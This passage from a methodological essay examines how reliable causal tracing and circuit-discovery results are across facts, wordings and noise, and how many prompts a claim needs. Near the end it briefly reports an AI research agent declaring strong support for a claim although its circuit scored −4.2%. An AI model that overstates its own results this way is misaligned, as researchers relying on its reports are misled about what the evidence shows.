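whatever the source of the variation. Suppose ten windows have exactly equal true effects, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The highest score will then exceed the true effect by 1.54 standard deviations on average. Chance could produce the whole gap of 8.6 percentage points if that standard deviation were about 5.6 points. This seems high for scores that already average ten draws of noise, so chance is probably not the whole explanation, but it could account for a good part of the gap.

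The attention results also suggest that the variation between facts is real. Choosing the attention window separately for each fact added only 2.9 points, although the corruption and the number of layers were the same as in the MLP test. If chance alone produced these gains, they should be similar for attention and MLPs, unless the MLP scores are much noisier. A direct test would choose each fact's best window using five of the noise draws and measure its effect with the other five. Any remaining advantage over the fixed window would not be due to lucky draws.

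The position of a peak can be less stable than its height. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports a trace of a prompt with the answer "Seattle" in Pythia-12B. Within groups of neighbouring layers, the probability rose and fell without a clear trend. The researchers see this as evidence that the layers in a group each contribute a noisy estimate of the same quantity. This is only one prompt in one model, but it shows that the best layer may differ little from its neighbours.

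*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), a study of grammar, calls it "opportunistic" to report only the peak layer. For one pair of related sentence contrasts, none of the 13 models had the same peak layer for both. The researchers instead reported the fraction of layers that showed an effect. For patching, they used a separate measurement to choose a reference layer, so the patching results could not influence the choice. Researchers tracing facts could do the same.

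Averages over large groups of facts seem much steadier. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the place where restoration worked best on average did not shift with the model's confidence. This supports a common region for recall, although single facts within each group could still differ.

### Facts with a different decisive token

Facts can differ in which token matters as well as in which layer. Meng and colleagues found that for the file system NTFS, the MLPs at the last token of the name were decisive for the answer "Microsoft", which is the usual pattern. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, the decisive MLPs were at the first word, "Windows", and some of the information also seemed to pass through attention at "Media".

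Restoring the vector at "Mitsubishi" brought back the model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered, but restoring the one at "Electric" had little effect. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame". In another case, no MLPs within the subject's name were decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt.

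The two company examples may be explained simply by the first word being enough for the answer. "Windows" suggests Microsoft whether or not "Media Player" follows. If this is the explanation, the last subject token matters most when the model needs the end of the name to identify the subject. A researcher could test this by comparing names that share a first word but have different answers with names that share both the first word and the answer.

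Meng and colleagues present these as individual cases and do not say how common they are. Such facts show a small or even negative effect at the last subject token, which lowers the average there, but a search for each fact's best place can still find a large effect at an earlier token. These facts could therefore explain part of the gap between 15.0% and 23.6%, even if the important layers were the same for every fact.

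### The same fact in other words

The peak layer can also change when only the wording changes, as the Eiffel Tower traces in *KnowledgeDebugger* showed. The table lists the wordings from those traces and three for the Space Needle, all traced in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
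| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so their clean activations at the end of the name are identical. If both peaks are at that token, the change from layer 16 to layer 20 could arise because the model uses different information about the name when processing the rest of the prompt, or because a different draw of noise moved the peak, but not because the model processed the name differently. Repeating the trace of one wording with fresh noise would show how far the peak moves by chance.

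The wording can also supply part of the answer. In the two Space Needle prompts that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layers 2 and 3. This did not happen when "downtown" came earlier in the sentence. The researchers suspect that the model associates "downtown" directly with "Seattle". They also note that most traces ended up in a similar region of the model, and that the variation needs proper study. Their examples are evidence against using one prompt to pick an exact layer, but they are compatible with recall happening across a broad region.

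The current year is a more extreme case. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) finds no layer or token position that matters consistently across four types of prompt that ask for the year directly. But the current year is an unusual fact, because the right answer keeps changing and the training text contains many different years.

The neurons found for a fact seem to vary with its wording even more than the layers do. Dai and colleagues removed much of this variation by keeping only neurons that they had found for enough wordings of a fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, kept the results for each wording separate. Their consistency score divides the number of neurons found for at least two wordings by the number found for any. They counted a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold with all three of the search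 methods they tried. They found that 42% of the facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b were inconsistent.

These percentages depend on the threshold, but nearly all the scores were low. With Dai and colleagues' search method, the average score is about 0.13 in GPT-2 and 0.05 in LLaMA3-8b. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in score between consistent and inconsistent facts, but they used that same score to divide the facts into the two groups, so the difference is not evidence that there are two distinct kinds of fact.

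Low overlap could mean the search is noisy. To check, the researchers set the neurons' weights to zero and measured how well this erased the fact. The table gives their scores for LLaMA3-8b. Higher is better in the first three columns, and the last column gives the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
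|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those of one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those of one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | Those of all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Those of all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording had some effect on that wording and almost none on the others. A purely noisy search would not produce this difference, so at least some of the neurons are specific to the wording. Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge neurons are associated with a question more than with a fact. Erasing the neurons for all wordings affected every wording but also greatly damaged the model in general. Some of that damage may come from erasing more neurons, and erasing the same number of random neurons would test this.

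An early stage of processing could still be stable despite these results. Dai and colleagues looked for neurons at the position where the model predicts the answer, and by then the model has processed the wording as well as the subject. Yona and colleagues looked instead at the end of the subject's name, and found that some cells responded consistently even when the requested attribute changed.

### Variation in the search for circuits

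Two papers from 2026 measured variation between prompts more systematically, but neither tested factual recall. Both used name completion, subject-verb agreement, and a task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. The second paper added two tasks on computer code. Both searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that account for most of a behaviour.

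Méloux and colleagues removed connections one at a time in GPT-2 small, on name completion and the year task, and measured the exact effect on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error to about 5% of the mean. But exact measurement takes too long for most models, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. With one common gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

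They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.561, so two circuits of 20 connections each would have about 14 in common. The results by task and model were:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
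|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The perfect score comes from a circuit with only one connection. Without that circuit, the average is 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its overlap is above 0.8, and no other circuit reached that level.

Overlap can be low even when the estimated effects change little. If two connections are almost equally important and only one is included in the circuit, a slight change in the data can swap them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases may explain some of the instability. They also varied several settings of the search at once and found 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80%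 of them. The circuits therefore came from a small part of the model, but they rarely contained exactly the same connections.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examines three kinds of variance and reaches a different conclusion about each.

The first, resampling variance, arises when a researcher draws new prompts from the same source. A better estimator of each activation's contribution reduces it. The usual method changes the input gradually from corrupted to clean, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in the activation. The new method multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 3, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The new method gives the correct contribution,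 3, while the usual method gives $1 \times (3+0)/2 = 1.5$. Across four models, the new method's circuits overlapped between samples of 1,000 prompts at least as much as the usual method's, and often more, but they did not reproduce the model's behaviour consistently better.

A better estimator does not remove the variance from rephrasing, because the model itself seems to use different connections for different sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt in the verb task, and these circuits fell into two groups according to their templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

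Using one sentence's circuit on another sentence could reverse which verb form was more probable. For "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. With the prompt's own circuit, the right form was still ahead by 0.07, but with the circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and", the wrong form was ahead by 0.22.

Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to paraphrase, with an average overlap of 0.80. But they did not paraphrase the verb task, where the other team found two separate groups. They also averaged over a whole dataset before choosing each circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

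Wu and colleagues call the third kind, sample-wise variance, "largely benign". It is the variation across prompts in how well one circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, measured as an error relative to the size of that behaviour. If the model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.54, the relative error is 8%. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is the same but the relative error is 400%. Extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a small effect. The same thing can happen to the recovered share when corruption hardly affects a fact, so an extreme share for one fact is weak evidence that its mechanism is unusual.

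The overlap figures do not apply to factual recall. In name completion, one procedure can handle every prompt, whereas each fact requires different stored information, so the important connections might vary even more between facts. But tracing usually compares a few dozen layers rather than tens of thousands of connections, so there are fewer ways for the selection to change.

Researchers therefore need to measure the variation in factual recall separately. They could trace each fact in several wordings, with several draws of noise for each wording, and compare how much the results vary between facts, between wordings of the same fact, and between draws. If each fact appears in only one wording, they can't separate variation between facts from variation between wordings.

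## How many prompts a claim needs

Tracing many facts in several wordings takes a lot of computation, so a researcher may use only a few prompts. In a hypothetical study, a researcher tests five facts, each in one wording, in a model with 32 layers. The researcher corrupts the subject, restores one layer at a time at the last subject token, and computes the recovered share for each prompt. In this example, the shares at any given layer have a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts.

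### The average at one layer

Suppose the researcher chose layer 15 before running the experiment, and the average share there is 0.40. If the five prompts are a random sample of the facts the claim covers, and the shares are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.40 \pm t\,\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.40 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.40 \pm 0.37$$

The multiplier $t$ is well above the usual 1.96 because five values also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. On this evidence, layer 15 might restore, on average, anywhere from almost none of the lost probability to more than three quarters of it. With 100 prompts, the interval would be ±0.06.

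The researcher can instead use the bootstrap. This means repeatedly drawing new samples from the same prompts, with replacement, averaging each sample, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Méloux and colleagues recommend routine bootstrapping for circuits, but it works badly with very few prompts. Here it would typically give about ±0.24, which is too narrow because the bootstrap doesn't account for how poorly five values represent the variation between facts.

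A weaker claim is that restoring layer 15 helps more often than it hurts. The sign test checks this by counting directions and ignoring sizes. If help and harm were equally likely, all five prompts would point the same way with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

So even a unanimous result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Six out of six would reach it, with a probability of 0.031.

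A claim that the layer matters for every fact, or nearly every fact, needs far more prompts. If a fraction $q$ of facts are exceptions, five random prompts will include none of them with probability $(1-q)^5$. This falls to 0.05 only when $q$ is 0.45, so after five prompts without an exception, the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that exceptions make up less than 45% of facts. To show with the same confidence that they make up less than 5%, the researcher would need 59 prompts without an exception.

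### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

Researchers often plot all the layers and then report the highest. Suppose that no layer has any effect. Each of the 32 averages will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{5} = 0.134$. The highest of 32 independent, normally distributed values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above their mean, so the expected peak is

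$$2.07 \times 0.134 \approx 0.28$$

A plot with a peak of 0.28 could easily be mistaken for a discovery. If 32 independent layers had no real effect, the chance that at least one would have a 95% interval entirely above zero is $1 - 0.975^{32}$, or 56%. Real layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information in the residual stream. That lowers the expected peak but doesn't remove the bias. Testing each layer with two corruptions and two measures would raise the number of comparisons from 32 to 128.

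One way to make an ordinary confidence interval valid is to choose the layer on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. With 100 prompts, the test half gives an interval of ±0.09. Splitting doesn't work with five prompts, because three test prompts give an interval of ±0.75, which is too wide to be useful.

Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Each of the 32 layers then has to pass at 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. A sign test needs at least 11 prompts to reach that level, even if they all point the same way. The table gives the results for averages and the other quantities worked out so far.

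| Prompts | Interval for one layer chosen beforehand | Interval corrected for 32 layers | Expected peak if no layer has an effect | Exceptions still possible if none appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.37 | ±1.03 | 0.28 | 45% |
| 10 | ±0.21 | ±0.42 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 20 | ±0.14 | ±0.25 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 59 | ±0.08 | ±0.13 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 100 | ±0.06 | ±0.10 | 0.06 | 3% |

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when layers are correlated. A researcher can allow for the correlation by multiplying each prompt's whole profile by +1 or −1 at random, averaging over prompts at each layer, recording the highest average, and repeating this many times. If no layer has an effect and the shares vary symmetrically around zero, the observed peak should be similar to the recorded ones. But five profiles have only $2^5 = 32$ combinations of signs, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value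 is 1/32, or about 0.031.

The same problem arises with any setting that a researcher chooses by its results. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) corrected some of the wrong answers that models gave to questions about images by amplifying an internal signal about the positions of objects. To check for selection bias, they chose the strength of the amplification using about 70% of the wrong answers and tested it on the rest. In six tests, it corrected 22% to 58% of the held-out wrong answers, while amplifying random directions corrected 0% to 19%.

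The comparison with random directions is useful because almost any disturbance will correct a few answers by luck. The evidence from this comparison was uneven. In one test, the position signal corrected 9 of 41 failures and a random direction corrected 7, which is no real evidence of a difference.

Searches for individual neurons involve many more comparisons. If none of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons had an effect, about 1,843 would pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level. The statistical review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples and proposes that statisticians develop methods for multiple testing in such searches.

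### Why few prompts cannot show that recall is spread

Now suppose the researcher compares layers 14 and 15 on the same five prompts, finds no significant difference, and concludes that recall is distributed evenly across the two layers. This doesn't follow, because a study this small would probably find no significant difference even if the layers differed substantially.

A power calculation gives the number of prompts needed to detect a difference of a given size. Say that the true difference is 0.1 and that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, the usual approximation is

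$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 71$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five prompts, that chance is only about 9%. The true difference would have to be about 0.5 for five prompts to give an 80% chance of detecting it.

To show that two layers are similar, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the layers differ by enough to matter. The researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter, for example anything between −0.1 and +0.1. They then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the true difference is above −0.1 and the other to show that it is below +0.1. Both tests succeed at the 0.05 level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that range.

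With five prompts, the 90% interval is ±0.29, so the test would fail even if the two layers had the same average. If the true difference is zero, the test needs about 78 prompts to have an 80% chance of succeeding. Showing that all 32 layers are similar would take more prompts, because the test would have to succeed for all 496 pairs of layers.

Using too few prompts can also make recall look more concentrated than it is. If all 32 layers have a true recovered share of 0.1, the effective number of sites is 32. But with an average of only five prompts, noise makes some layers look much stronger than others, and the calculated number would be around 12. With 100 prompts, it would be about 29. The same small study could therefore seem to support an even distribution, because it finds no significant differences between layers, and a concentrated one, because its effective number is low.

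*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report a negative result. The researchers tested whether Pythia models copy common and rare tokens by different mechanisms. An automated search on tokens from different frequency ranges found circuits with different connections, but these circuits also worked well on tokens from the other ranges. The researchers found no reliable evidence that each circuit was specialised for its own range.

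Bayat Makou and colleagues also reported that their test had 80% power only for accuracy differences of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different groups of components, and the same procedure detected the difference. These checks make the negative result much more informative than a non-significant p-value alone. The result doesn't extend to individual token positions, which they did not test.

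### Paraphrases and repeated measurements

The researcher could enlarge the study cheaply by writing ten paraphrases of each of the five facts. This gives 50 prompts, but two paraphrases of a fact are likely to give more similar results than two unrelated facts. If $m$ is the number of facts, $k$ the number of wordings of each, and $\rho$ the correlation between the shares for two wordings of the same fact, the prompts are worth

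$$\frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{50}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 9$$

independent prompts when the correlation is 0.5. More paraphrases would hardly help. However many the researcher wrote, five facts could never be worth more than 5/0.5, or ten, independent prompts. If the correlation were only 0.1, the 50 prompts would be worth about 26.

The simplest correct analysis is to average the results over the ten wordings of each fact and treat the five averages as the data. With the correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval is about ±0.28. Wrongly treating all 50 prompts as independent would give ±0.09.

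Repeated draws of noise on the same prompt measure that fact's effect more precisely but do not add facts to the sample. Meng and colleagues used ten draws per prompt, and their sample is still 1,000 facts, not 10,000. Facts that share a relation may also form a cluster. Testing a hundred landmarks and their cities could give a narrow confidence interval for landmarks without showing whether the result holds for people's professions or companies' products.

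### Keeping only the facts that the model gets right

Researchers usually exclude prompts that the model answers incorrectly, since there is no correct recall to trace. But the remaining facts are not a random sample of all facts, and the mechanism behind them may differ from that for other facts.

Suppose half of all facts are easy, with an average recovered share of 0.8 at some layer, and half are hard, with an average of 0.4. The overall average is 0.6. If the model answers 90% of the easy facts and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and we keep only the prompts it answers correctly, three quarters of them are about easy facts and the average rises to 0.7. Testing more prompts makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Causal tracing seems plausibly subject to this bias, because the comparison of masked diffusion models with ordinary ones found the highest peaks for the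 most confident predictions.

The filter is stricter in experiments with pairs of prompts. Cui and colleagues kept a pair only if the model answered both correctly. Pixtral-12B was not accurate enough to yield 100 such pairs, so they used 50. When they removed information about position before patching, some conditions had far fewer pairs and some had none. The filter can therefore remove the most evidence where a model performs worst.

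Excluding wrong answers is reasonable if the claim is explicitly about facts the model answers correctly. Researchers should then report how many facts they started with and how many they kept. They could also check whether the result changes with the model's confidence, or trace some of the excluded facts.

### Stopping as soon as the result looks convincing

A researcher might start with a few prompts, compute a 95% confidence interval, and add more prompts if the result is unclear. An ordinary 95% interval is not valid under this procedure, because each check is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. With five equally spaced checks, the probability of at least one false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

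Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. The method applies to any score between 0 and 1, including a recovered share cut off at those limits. The simpler version uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a sample size $n$ fixed in advance and an error rate $\delta$, the half-width of the interval is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

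For 100 prompts and an error rate of 5%, this interval is ±0.14. It is wider than the earlier ±0.06 because it assumes only that the scores lie within known limits. To allow for checks after every prompt, Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ a share of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$. The interval after 100 prompts then widens to ±0.26.

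A second version is less wasteful when the scores vary little. For every possible true average $m$, it imagines a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether each new score $B_t$ will be above or below $m$:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m)\big)$$

$\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score is known. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore, at any time, discard every $m$ for which the capital has reached 20.

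Suppose every prompt gives full recovery, so each score is 1. Against a true average of 0.90, the largest bet Asiaee allows multiplies the capital by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 1.05$ each time, so it takes 62 prompts to reach 20. The method needed a similar number, 64 trials, in a test on an image classifier where the explanation was a complete copy of the network.

The main language-model test used the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Asiaee restored sets of attention heads from a known circuit and counted the prompt pairs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the average recovered share was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

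| Heads restored | Average recovered share | Pairs needed for at least 0.90 | Pairs needed for at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The number of prompts a claim needs depends strongly on how far the average is above the threshold. For 13 heads, the margin is 0.072 for the first claim and only 0.022 for the second. For seven heads, the margin for the second claim is 0.009, and establishing that claim takes 1,545 pairs. For 13 heads, the Hoeffding version needed 1,875 pairs to reach the lower threshold, and 2,000 pairs were not enough to reach the higher one.

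These numbers do not apply directly to factual recall, because single layers in causal tracing usually have smaller and more variable effects than the circuit, which recovers nearly everything on almost every prompt. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 also changes the average more for weak sites. In the imagined study, a layer with no average effect would average about 0.12 after the cut-off, because its negative scores would count as zero.

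The guarantee also covers only the prompts and interventions that the researcher specified. In the image classifier, one simplified version of the network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value for another image, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Testing more prompts would make either estimate more precise, but would not show which one is relevant to the claim.

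### Would a random network give the same result?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found brain regions whose activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons to show how such false positives arise.

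*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests interpretability methods on neural networks with random weights. If a method finds a convincing explanation in such a network, a similar explanation of a trained network is weak evidence that the trained network has learned anything. In one simple example, using BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews, many combinations of layer and activation pattern correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these results.

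Harder cases remain after the correction because the effect is real, even though the model did not learn it in training. The researchers trained probes to predict a review's sentiment from the activations of the trained BERT. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomly reinitialised versions of the model. A review's words already contain information about its sentiment, and some of that information remains after passing through random layers.

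To test a result in this way, a researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ random ones. If $r$ of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are just enough to get below the 0.05 threshold, since the lowest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. The test can need little compute, because researchers can randomise only some layers, or rotate the activations, instead of training new models.

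These experiments concerned probes, and the test needs some adaptation for causal tracing. A network with random weights does not predict "Seattle", so corrupting the prompt removes almost no probability for a restoration to recover. A researcher could instead measure how much of the corruption's overall effect on the logits a restoration undoes. The late site would appear in any network, so the useful test is whether a random network also has something like the early site.

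Control interventions within the trained model may be more useful for facts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers who use patching also patch in activations from unrelated runs and test families of prompts they did not use to find the site. Jang and colleagues used the first of these controls. They inserted a state from a prompt about another country, and it worked almost as well as the matching state. Testing five prompts with this control could prevent a mistake that testing 500 prompts without it would not.

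Testing more prompts doesn't help distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for a network with two redundant sites. A circuit with only the first site, one with only the second, and one with both all reproduce the output on every prompt. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves the two single-site circuits. Only interventions on the separate sites can show that the network contains both.

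### Conclusions from two questions

In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) supports a conclusion with very few examples. Bahador fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 abstracts about epilepsy and concluded that knowledge of definitions is localised, while knowledge of associations is distributed. The published evidence is three patching results on two questions, described as representative examples. One question asks what "IEDs" are, and the other asks what a certain kind of electrical discharge in the brain is associated with.

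Bahador tested only one definition question and one association question, so a difference in the results could come from those particular questions rather than their types. Bahador also patched different places for the two questions. For the definition, patching the final output layer recovered 100% of the logit difference. That layer produces the logits, so restoring its output would give full recovery for any question, and the result is not evidence that definitions are localised.

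The other two results contain errors of calculation. For the association question, patching an MLP layer raised the logit difference from −0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.76 in the clean run. Bahador reports this as 56% recovery, but the formula in the paper gives

$$\frac{0.43 - (-0.34)}{0.76 - (-0.34)} = 0.70$$

In the third result, the patch recovered about 86%. The paper gives the recovery as 13.6%, which is the share the patch failed to recover. The correct figure reverses the paper's conclusion that this other layer contributes little. The abstract reports significant differences between layers at p < 0.01, but the paper describes no statistical test, and a sign test on two questions cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.5.

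Interpretability reports written by AI research agents also often lack tests of statistical significance. When *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) checked such reports for consistency, this was the most frequent failure. In one report, the agent concluded that the evidence strongly supported its claim, although the circuit's performance was −4.2%.

### When fifty prompts were as good as a hundred

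Larger samples are not always necessary. Cui and colleagues ran their patching experiments with 50 pairs of prompts and later with 100, and compared the largest effect across layers for 132 combinations of experiment, model and direction. The median change was 0.010, for an effect that can range from −1 to 1. Of the 119 combinations they could test, five differed significantly at the 0.05 level, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

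They also report that the confidence intervals overlapped in 129 of the 132 cases. The small median change is better evidence because it shows directly how little most estimates moved. The overlap is less informative because the larger sample often included the smaller one, and a lack of significant differences does not prove that the two sets of results were equivalent.

Fifty pairs were enough for most of these experiments partly because the tasks were very uniform. In the synthetic tasks, every image contained three equally spaced objects, and many patches changed the answer almost every time or almost never. The effects of patching only the objects were less stable. In one model, Gemma-3-4b, their median change was 0.061 and the largest was 0.234. Facts vary much more than these images do, so 50 facts may give less precise results than 50 images.

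### When a handful is enough

A single prompt can establish that a behaviour occurs at least once, but not how common it is. Meng and colleagues' trace of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, was enough to disprove the claim that the last subject token is always decisive. Patching with a fixed pair of prompts gives the same result each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no sampling error to estimate. If the corruption is random noise, the result varies between draws, so the researcher should repeat them for that prompt.

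A few prompts can also be useful for finding hypotheses to test later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts such exploratory work from its statistical requirements. A researcher might use five prompts to choose a layer and then test that choice on 100 new prompts, as long as the test results exclude the original five.

Five prompts can support a claim about an average if the effect is very large and nearly uniform. Suppose the recovered shares at one layer average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.3. The 95% interval is then ±0.06. Correcting for 32 layers widens it to only ±0.17, so the high average is unlikely to come from picking the largest of 32 noisy averages.

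But this calculation assumes that the other facts resemble the five in the sample. If one fact in five used a different mechanism, a random sample of five would include none of those facts 33% of the time, and the results would look just as uniform.
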